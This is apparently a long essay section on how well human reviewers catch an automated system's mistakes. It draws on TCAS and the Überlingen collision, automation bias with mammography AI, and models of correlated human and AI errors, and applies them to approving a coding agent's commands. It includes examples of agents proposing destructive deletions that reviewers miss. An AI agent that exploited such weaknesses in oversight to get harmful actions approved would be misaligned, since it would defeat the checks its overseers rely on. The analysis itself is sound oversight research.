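The pilots in these experiments could choose from several routes or airports, while a reviewer who answers an approval request has a narrower choice. An aviation experiment on "management by consent" comes close to the reviewer's situation. In management by consent, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an automated system proposes a goal or an action and needs the person's agreement before it goes ahead. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers.

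Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the goals in the clearance were incompatible. For instance, a clearance might require an aircraft to lose height faster than its speed limit allows. In others, the clearance made sense but the aircraft's automation carried it out incorrectly. The pilots could have found either kind of conflict by comparing the clearance, the automation's plan and what the aircraft could do.

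*Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports that pilots often failed to notice conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine's actions go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting conflicts in how the automation carried out a clearance. This is discouraging for approval requests, because these are the mistakes a reviewer is there to catch. A programmer may easily notice that a task makes no sense, but an agent's faulty command for a sensible task is harder to spot, because the programmer has to know what the command will do as well as what they wanted.

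The pilots had reason to be alert because every descent contained a conflict, whereas most proposals in ordinary work are fine. However, the experiment can't show that the proposals caused the misses. It varied the type of conflict, the time pressure and the display, but all the pilots were giving or refusing consent. Pilots who had to program the same descents themselves might have overlooked some of the conflicts too. The experiment also didn't measure whether the proposals made the pilots consider fewer alternatives.

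### When crews should obey at once

Airlines train crews to immediately follow commands from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. TCAS gives two types of message. A traffic advisory is a status report warning that another aircraft may come too close. Crews should use it to look for the other aircraft and prepare, but should not manoeuvre because of it alone. A resolution advisory is a command, such as "climb" or "descend", that usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. TCAS is designed on the assumption that the crew will begin to respond within about five seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate commands so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

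On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were on a collision course at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds later, the automated collision avoidance system on board the aircraft (TCAS) instructed the passenger jet to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. The cargo crew obeyed. A pilot on the passenger jet pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the jet kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, and all 71 people on board both died.

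In its 2004 report, Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, listed the descent against the TCAS command among the immediate causes, along with the controller's late reaction. It also found that the rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the passenger plane's crew weren't simply ignoring a clear rule. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that crews should follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

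At Überlingen, the passenger jet's crew followed the controller's instruction, which was independent of TCAS, and the two aircraft fatally collided. The controller had worse information than TCAS. He was working alone at two workstations while technicians had part of his equipment out of service. He didn't know what TCAS had told the crews, and he gave the passenger jet the wrong direction for the other aircraft.

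Obedience is the better policy here for several reasons. The crew have only seconds to act, which is too little time to collect evidence and compare options. TCAS has the narrow task of choosing a vertical manoeuvre that keeps two aircraft apart. Engineers tested its logic on large numbers of simulated encounters and studied its performance in service. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, while a late one can be fatal. TCAS also coordinates the commands it gives the two aircraft, so a crew that follows its own judgement instead can make the other crew's correct manoeuvre dangerous.

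Even so, crews don't have to obey TCAS commands in every circumstance. A stall warning or a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority. TCAS also fell short at Überlingen, where it did not reverse its command to the cargo aircraft when the passenger jet kept descending. A later version of the software, 7.1, handles such reversals better.

Most requests from a coding agent are very different from the instructions pilots get from TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system. The agent could propose almost any command. If it asks to delete a folder, the programmer has time to look inside first, and deleting the wrong folder may destroy months of work. Some requests are urgent, such as one to disconnect a server during a break-in. But urgency alone doesn't justify obeying the agent, because pilots are expected to obey TCAS on the strength of testing on the specific decision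 it makes.

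## Computer-aided detection and AI suggestions in medical imaging

Software that helps doctors read medical images has a narrow task, as TCAS does, and researchers have tested it on that task many times. But nobody expects doctors to obey it. The reader, usually a radiologist, has the whole image on the screen and can normally look at any part of it again. Studies of these readers therefore test whether people still use the evidence in front of them after a machine has given its answer.

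Most of the studies use mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes take to find cancer in women without symptoms. A mammogram reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers they flag, and their specificity is the share of healthy women they clear. Here an error of omission is a cancer missed because the software didn't mark it, and an error of commission is a healthy woman recalled for more tests because of a false mark.

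### How marks and suggestions reach the reader

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on a medical image for a human reader. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a commercial AI system that scores suspicious spots from 0 to 100. Spots that score 10 or more appear as coloured marks on the image, and the highest spot score becomes the score for the whole examination. The researchers counted examinations with a score of 40 or more as positive, a threshold they had chosen in earlier work so that the software would clear about as many healthy women as an average screening radiologist does.

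An unmarked area therefore scored below 10 but isn't necessarily healthy. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the software leaves fewer cancers unmarked but adds more false marks. The scores are also easy to misread. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer.

Other systems suggest a conclusion, such as a grade on the BI-RADS scale that radiologists use for mammograms. The scale runs from 1 (nothing to report) through 3 (probably harmless) to 5 (very likely cancer), and the grade largely determines what happens next, such as a routine letter, a follow-up scan or a biopsy. Accepting a suggested grade therefore usually means accepting the next step too, which makes it closer to a proposed action than a mark on an image is.

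Hospitals can bring this output into the reading in several ways:

- For a second look, the reader studies the image alone, forms an opinion, and only then opens the marks and reconsiders.
- For support during the reading, also called concurrent reading, the marks are available from the start.
- As a separate reader, the software gives its own verdict, which replaces one of two human readings.

An approval request most resembles support during the reading, because the person sees the machine's answer before forming their own. This kind of support also has the more worrying record. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research in which radiologists with concurrent CAD read faster but less thoroughly, and found fewer cancers than radiologists without CAD.

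Using AI as a separate reader builds on double reading, which is standard in Sweden. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flags it, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced the second radiologist. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, this halved the number of independent human readings and kept cancer detection about the same, but 38% more cases needed a discussion.

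An AI that works as a separate reader can still influence people who see its verdict before giving their own. The same paper reports an experiment in which either an AI or a person gave the first opinion and a human second reader followed. The second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a person, so people don't always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. But final accuracy was lower when the AI went first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers set.

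### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi and colleagues tested errors of omission directly in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography* (2004). When CAD had failed to mark a cancer on a mammogram, readers with CAD were more likely to miss it than readers without CAD. Later experiments have shown the same pattern. *The message matters* describes an "over-reliance effect", in which correct marks reduce missed cancers, but absent or misplaced marks lead to more misses than having no CAD.

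Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) found that CAD improved the detection of relatively easy cancers but reduced the detection of difficult ones. Less skilled readers benefited, while the most skilled did worse on the difficult cancers. An average across all readers can hide this loss, because a hospital has many ordinary readers and many easy cancers. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that the loss may be because radiologists rely on CAD more when they are unsure of their own decision. Difficult cancers make radiologists unsure and are also the ones the software is likely to miss.

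Current AI systems can have a similar effect. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

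On the cancers that the AI had missed, the eye tracker recorded the readers' gaze pausing 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer without taking it in, like the participants in Manzey's life-support simulation.

In the same experiment, specificity on 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, the opposite of what would be expected if readers simply followed the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms, on which the AI had placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without AI, but only two did with AI. A low score may have reassured readers that a marked spot was probably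 harmless.

In the second round, readers flagged fewer of these selected cases, whether or not the woman had cancer. This could also be because they had become less inclined to recall anyone, for reasons unrelated to the AI. The experiment can't rule this out because the reading with AI always came second. But a general shift of that kind would have to be very large to lower sensitivity from 71% to 39%.

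Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar shift in a larger set. Three radiologists at two Swedish hospitals did double readings and consensus discussions for 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They did this first without AI and then, after six weeks, with it.

| Result after the consensus discussion | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 67% | 86% |
| Average time for a double reading | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

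With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed before, a net loss of 23. In their individual readings, they dropped a suspicion 168 times after seeing the AI's output and added one six times. About a third of the dropped suspicions were cancers. The radiologists were more likely to change their minds about subtle signs, such as slight tissue distortion, than about specks of calcium, which are easier to see.

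Whether this made the radiologists worse depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm, since they also cleared 71 more healthy women. Without AI, the study radiologists recalled a third of the healthy women, probably because they had noticed the unusually high number of cancers in the set. The original readings of these mammograms in ordinary screening had a specificity of 98%, so routine readers have far fewer false alarms to eliminate.

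Other eye-tracking results are more favourable. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they scored 4% higher on a measure of how well they separated cancers from healthy breasts, while sensitivity, specificity and reading time didn't differ. The original paper, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), says the radiologists searched more efficiently with AI, spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This could be the same habit that hurt Taib's readers. Looking less at unmarked tissue saves effort when the AI's marks are right, but it can lead a reader to miss a cancer that the AI failed to mark.

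### CAD in routine screening

An older generation of CAD had also done well in early tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 that had originally seemed normal but came from women who developed cancer before their next screening. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it. The share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

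The software put 340 marks on those 120 cases, about 2.8 per woman. At that rate, in a screening programme where radiologists find about five cancers per 1,000 women, it would make roughly 2,800 marks for every five cancers. A reader has to dismiss nearly all of these marks and can easily dismiss a correct one with them.

Hospitals in the United States adopted CAD widely, and insurers paid for it, before there were large studies of its routine use. Fenton and colleagues (2007) linked CAD to more recalls of healthy women without a clear gain in cancer detection, and Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no improvement in accuracy. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, blames these disappointing results on both the technology and the way hospitals evaluated it, introduced it and read images with it. The two studies compared hospitals and radiologists in ordinary practice, so they can't show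 how much of the disappointment came from automation bias and how much from CAD's poor marks on the images. They do show that a gain in a reading experiment may not appear in routine practice.

### False marks and wrong grades

To measure errors of commission, researchers have to deliberately give readers wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

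| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups of radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the suggestion was right, but by almost 26 points when it was wrong. Someone who saw only the cases with correct suggestions would have concluded that experience hardly mattered. Even the very experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

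These percentages don't predict what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. As with Skitka's students, the frequent errors may have made the readers warier than they would be at work, and the lack of consequences may have made them less careful.

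The researchers also acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If they would have graded 60% correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20. A wrong grade also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart.

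Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found a gap of similar size among 92 radiologists, who graded both breasts on 15 mammograms. They gave the correct grade 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. They could grade without seeing the suggestion, which stayed hidden until they clicked a button, but they opened it in 84% of cases. Neither coloured maps of the areas that supposedly explained the suggestion nor a video about the weaknesses of medical AI made a significant difference to their errors. The study has three authors in common with that of Dratsch and colleagues and used the same method of planting wrong grades, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

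The 92 radiologists sometimes disagreed with the AI, but when they did, they were wrong 70% of the time, mostly because the AI was right on 22 of the 30 breasts. Telling them to disagree more often would have made many of them less accurate, since they needed to disagree specifically where the AI was wrong.

### Smaller and absent effects

Later experiments with real AI systems found smaller effects, and sometimes none. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery. Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had made at least one false mark. When reading with AI, the radiologists were told to look at the marks before the original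 images, which should make the marks especially influential.

On the falsely marked spots, the researchers counted how often readers said an aneurysm was "certainly not present", the correct answer.

| Three readers in each group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

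Only the change among the inexperienced readers was statistically significant. They also recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of the 30 false marks, compared with nine when they saw the same spots unmarked. But they also gained the most from the software, finding 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI. Some of the readers who no longer answered "certainly not present" may have moved only to "likely not present", which is doubt rather than a wrong diagnosis.

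Each group had only three readers, so one cautious person could change a group's result. The experiment also shows that people can act on a false mark without believing it. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm, and better training in reading scans would not remove that pressure.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied how people changed their answers after seeing AI feedback. They recruited 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, and asked each to assess up to three arm or hand examinations from a set of 21. Participants first said whether they saw an injury or other abnormality. They then saw a coloured map of where the AI had focused, and finally the AI's diagnosis with a confidence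 figure. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

| Accuracy | Before any AI output | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Across both groups, the improvement when the AI was right was statistically significant, but the researchers reported no significant change when it was wrong. Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7% of answers, significantly more than the 19.3% for radiographers.

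Before seeing any AI output, both groups were more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. If the researchers had compared only the final answers, they would have found that qualified radiographers did about equally well with right and wrong advice (65.2% and 64.3%), and might have concluded that the advice had no effect. Researchers who compare only final answers in other experiments could make the same mistake.

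The radiographers' fall of about four points is much smaller than the steep fall that Dratsch and colleagues found. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's output, which may have protected them. The AI was also wrong so often that they had good reason to distrust it, and their trust did fall during the study. But many of them read the X-rays on a phone, and their accuracy was barely better than guessing, so the data were noisy and could have hidden a small effect.

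Another study in which people answered before seeing the AI's assessment also found few changes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists graded 223 breasts alone. Four weeks later, they saw their own grades again together with an AI's assessment and changed only 9.7% of the grades. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, the share that the trainees also graded as suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Some of this improvement could come from having a second look, because no group reassessed the mammograms without AI.

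### What experience protects against

These results are less contradictory if we separate false marks from missing ones. The very experienced radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment were not swayed by false marks, and the very experienced group in Dratsch's was the least likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. But Taib's readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, did much worse on cancers the AI had left unmarked, and CAD hindered the most skilled readers in Povyakalo's study. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, drew the same contrast in an editorial on Taib's experiment.

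A plausible reason is that a false mark draws the reader's attention to a specific spot, which an expert can examine and recognise as, for example, a harmless loop in a blood vessel. When a cancer is unmarked, the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as if the software weren't there. Expertise in judging abnormalities is little help if the reader never examines the area containing the cancer.

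The evidence for this explanation is uneven. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference between radiologists with more and less experience of mammography, even though the study's incorrect AI suggestions included grades that were too high. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the study may have had too few specialists to detect a difference. No experiment discussed here gave each reader equal numbers of false and missing marks and compared readers with different levels of experience.

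### The screening trials

Reading experiments contain far more AI errors than ordinary work does. The strongest evidence from ordinary work is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software first sorted the mammograms by risk. About 90% went to one radiologist instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and that radiologist could consult the AI's output.

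Sánchez brings together the trial's three analyses. The first covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The later analyses give the fuller picture:

| MASAI result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
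| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from the analysis of all 105,934 women, in which the AI group also needed 44.2% fewer screen readings. Interval cancers are those that come to light after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. They include the cancers that readers missed, so they should have become more common if AI support had made radiologists careless on a large scale. They didn't, although the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%.

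MASAI didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman), so the additional cancers found don't show that screening with AI saves more lives. The trial also tested only one AI system in one country. It mostly compared one radiologist using AI with two radiologists working without it, so it can't show how the AI affected any single radiologist's judgement.

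Studies in other countries found similar results, but with weaker designs. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same number of women. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences could account for part of the gain. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in Aberdeen, AI helped find 11 cancers among 10,889 women, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

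### How bad advice can mislead while the average improves

The trials and the reading experiments measure different things. An experiment such as Taib's shows what happens to readers when the AI is wrong. A trial combines the cases where it is right with the cases where it is wrong, in the proportions that occur in practice. If *e* is the share of cases where the AI is wrong, then:

average change = (1 − *e*) × gain when the AI is right − *e* × loss when the AI is wrong

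Suppose a group of women has 100 cancers that a careful reader could see, and that readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on any cancer the AI leaves unmarked, as Taib's readers did. The effect depends heavily on how many cancers the AI leaves unmarked:

| Cancers left unmarked, out of 100 | Extra cancers missed among them | Gain needed on the marked cancers to break even |
|---|---|---|
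| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 percentage points |
| 35 | 11.2 | 17.2 percentage points |

The second row matches the mix in Taib's experiment, where the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. With that mix, the AI would have to help readers a lot on the marked cancers to make up for the harm on the unmarked ones, whereas a modest improvement is enough with the mix in the first row. Readers can therefore find more cancers overall even if the AI badly misleads them on every cancer it leaves unmarked. Rainey's participants show this on a small scale, since their overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.6% even though the AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations and lowered their accuracy on those examinations.

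The value of *e* depends on the software, the threshold, the X-ray machines and the women who come for screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed from those they had used before. A hospital that installs a system with a good trial record may get more errors than the trial did, and its readers may have become less likely to notice them.

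Average performance can reasonably inform a hospital's decision about whether to use AI, because the hospital wants to find more cancers with the radiologists it has. But it is a poor guide to whether a person will stop an AI agent's harmful command, which is what the false approval rate measures. Screening also has safeguards that a single approval lacks. A woman whom a radiologist recalls by mistake has more tests before anyone treats her, and another radiologist may find a missed cancer at the next screening. If a person mistakenly approves a command that deletes a database, there may be no later check to prevent the harm.

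## What it means for a reviewer to judge independently

A person who checks an agent's proposals adds protection only by catching the agent's mistakes. This is why reviewers are asked to judge "independently", but the word has at least three meanings, and a reviewer can be independent in one sense but not in the others.

A verdict is causally independent of a proposal if the reviewer would have reached the same verdict without seeing the proposal. For a mammogram, we can easily imagine the same radiologist reading the same image without the software's marks. The comparison is harder to imagine for an approval request, because perhaps nobody had thought about deleting the `build-cache` folder until the agent asked to. One solution is to ask whether the programmer would have given the same answer if they had considered the deletion without knowing that the agent wanted it.

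A reviewer's errors are statistically independent of the agent's if the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong whether the agent is right or wrong. Independence is a pattern across many decisions, so one verdict is not enough to establish it. A reviewer who approves everything is at the opposite extreme, because they are wrong exactly when the agent is.

Independence of evidence means that the reviewer has sources other than the machine's own account. For example, a programmer has such a source when they open the folder themselves instead of relying only on the agent's description of it.

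### Independent in one sense but not another

Skitka's students had independent evidence in their gauges, but many followed the aid's wrong instructions anyway, so their verdicts were not causally independent.

A reviewer can also gather independent evidence that doesn't reveal a defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed the problem. If a project's standard tests pass for both good and bad edits, a programmer can't use them to tell whether the agent's edit is good.

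Conversely, a reviewer may be uninfluenced by an agent's proposal but still rely on the agent for evidence. Suppose an agent summarizes what is on a disk and recommends deleting the folder `build-cache`, but the programmer is shown only the summary. The programmer also decides to delete the folder. If the summary leaves out that the folder holds the only copy of a colleague's results, the programmer and the agent will make the same mistake.

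Even people with their own evidence and no contact with the machine can fail on the same cases. Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs safer by having separate teams write several versions. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recount the best-known test, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already offered the explanation that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

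The same cases seem to be difficult for both radiologists and computer-aided detection (CAD) software. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues found in *Computer Aided Detection* that the software tended to miss the cancers that readers missed without its help.

A machine can also change people's verdicts without making their errors follow its own. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, consider readers who have come to distrust CAD and ignore its advice, but find its marks distracting. These readers might make more mistakes than they would alone, but if all the images were equally difficult, those mistakes would be no more common where the software was wrong than where it was right.

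None of these kinds of independence makes a reviewer competent. A reviewer who decided every request by tossing a coin would be causally and statistically independent of the agent, but would approve about half of its harmful actions.

### The chance that both are wrong

Suppose each case has one right and one wrong answer, so a mistake gets through whenever the machine and the reviewer are both wrong. Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the machine errs on case *x*, and *h*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer, working alone, errs on it. If neither sees the other's work, the probability that both err on that case is *a*(*x*) × *h*(*x*).

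To get the rate for all cases, we average this product, giving more weight to the cases that come up more often. Writing E for an average over cases, the rate is E[*ah*]. The covariance of two quantities is defined as the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov(*a*, *h*) = E[*ah*] − E[*a*] × E[*h*]

Rearranging this gives the joint failure rate:

rate at which both fail = E[*a*] × E[*h*] + Cov(*a*, *h*)

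The first term is the product of the two average error rates, and the covariance corrects it. The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the reviewer, and negative if the reviewer tends to make fewer errors on those cases than on others.

Strigini and colleagues applied this formula to readers and CAD. It came from research on multi-version software, which *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) surveys. If two versions come from the same process and are likely to fail on the same inputs, the covariance can't be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that it can be negative when the teams have to use different methods, because one method may work well where the other works badly. The pair can then fail together less often than two independent versions would.

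An invented example shows how much the covariance can matter. Half the cases are easy and half are hard. The machine errs on 1% of the easy cases and 19% of the hard ones, an average of 10%. A reviewer working alone errs on 2% and 38%, an average of 20%. Multiplying the averages suggests that both will be wrong on 2% of cases, or 200 out of 10,000. The true figure is higher:

| Out of 10,000 cases | Easy | Hard | Total |
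|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is wrong | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Both are wrong, reviewer works alone | 1 | 361 | 362 |
| Both are wrong, reviewer sees the wrong proposal | 5 | 665 | 670 |

The machine makes nearly all its mistakes on the hard cases, where the reviewer is also weak, so both are wrong together on 3.6% of cases. The covariance between their errors accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that. The last row assumes that seeing a wrong proposal raises the reviewer's error rate to 10% on easy cases and 70% on hard ones, which brings the joint rate to 6.7%. Such an increase is plausible. In the experiments that Alberdi and colleagues describe, readers without CAD missed 46% of the cancers on images where the software had placed no marks, and a similar group with CAD missed 67%.

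These results look worse as false approval rates. The reviewer would let through 36% of the machine's mistakes when working alone and 67% after seeing the proposals. A manager who knew only that the reviewer errs on 20% of cases might expect them to let through 20%.

The rise from 20% to 36% has nothing to do with automation bias, because the reviewer in that row never sees what the machine proposed. That reviewer would need to get better at the hard cases or hand them to someone with different strengths, and a warning not to trust the machine wouldn't help. The rise from 36% to 67% comes from seeing the proposals, so hiding them until the reviewer has decided could prevent it.

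### When the reviewer sees the machine's answer

Strigini and colleagues doubted that the simple formula would describe CAD in use, because readers who can see the marks may judge differently than they would without them. Their second model gives each reader two error rates for each type of case, one for when the machine is right and one for when it is wrong. The gap between the two rates measures how closely the reader's success follows the machine's.

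They illustrated this with made-up but realistic numbers for women who have cancer:

| Type of cancer | Software fails to mark it | Reader misses it when the software marks it | Reader misses it when the software doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% of cancers) | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult (10% of cancers) | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures, readers miss 18.9% of all cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on easy cancers, which are nine times as common as difficult ones, would lower this only to 18.7%, because readers detect easy cancers almost as well without a correct mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. A developer trying to make an agent safer could likewise achieve little by reducing errors that reviewers already catch.

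A large gap between the two rates doesn't prove that the software influenced the reader. Strigini and colleagues point out that a group of cases labelled "difficult" may contain some that both the reader and the software usually get right and others that both usually get wrong. The reader would then do better on the cases the software gets right, even if the reader ignored the software. To tell influence from shared difficulty, researchers need to know how the reader does on the same cases without the software.

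### How closely human and AI errors overlap

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using tasks that resemble AI oversight, such as checking facts, detecting deception and judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe. They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions, and counted the most common of three people's answers as the human answer to each question. People working without help got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%.

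People and the model were both wrong on 22% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 13%. People were right on about 76% of the questions that the model got right, but on only 37% of those it got wrong. They had not seen the model's answers, so the overlap in errors comes from questions that were hard for both.

When people could see three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on questions it got right. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7%. When an AI instead split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell similarly.

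The questions about unsafe plans for agents are the most relevant to approval requests. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and don't establish that the help caused the drop. They also chose tasks on which AI models do poorly, and the overlap could be larger or smaller in everyday work.

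*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that human reviewers can share blind spots with one another as long as they don't find the same cases hard as the machine whose work they review. It is responding to the objection that people are too alike to rely on, because they read the same textbooks and copy the same habits, and because the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes. It cites evidence that tiny changes to an image that reliably fool AI classifiers affect people only when they have very little time to look, and even then affect them much less than the classifiers.

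That evidence is about images, and judging images is quite different from judging shell commands. Shi and colleagues' results are more relevant and partly support the reply. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of two different models, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. People's errors overlapped less with a model's than another model's did, but they were far from independent.

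An organisation could in principle measure how much its own reviewers' errors overlap with the AI's. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals do this before they adopt a language model for diagnosis. In their invented example, a doctor errs on 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model on 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would err on 0.71% of cases, but they do so on 1.5%, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if its errors coincide with the doctor's more than 1.2 times as often as expected for independent errors.

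This test needs a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues calculate that even a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. A software team is unlikely to see enough harmful proposals in ordinary use to run such a test.

A person can also influence the machine. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which doctors worked with an AI model. When the model answered after the doctor, it gave all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. This matters for agents because the reviewer is often the person who wrote the task. If a programmer wrongly tells an agent that a folder contains only temporary files, the agent may propose deleting it, and the programmer will approve because of the same mistake.

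### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a value or answer they saw first. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect on people's estimates. The number therefore doesn't have to come from a machine, and people don't have to believe it is a good guide.

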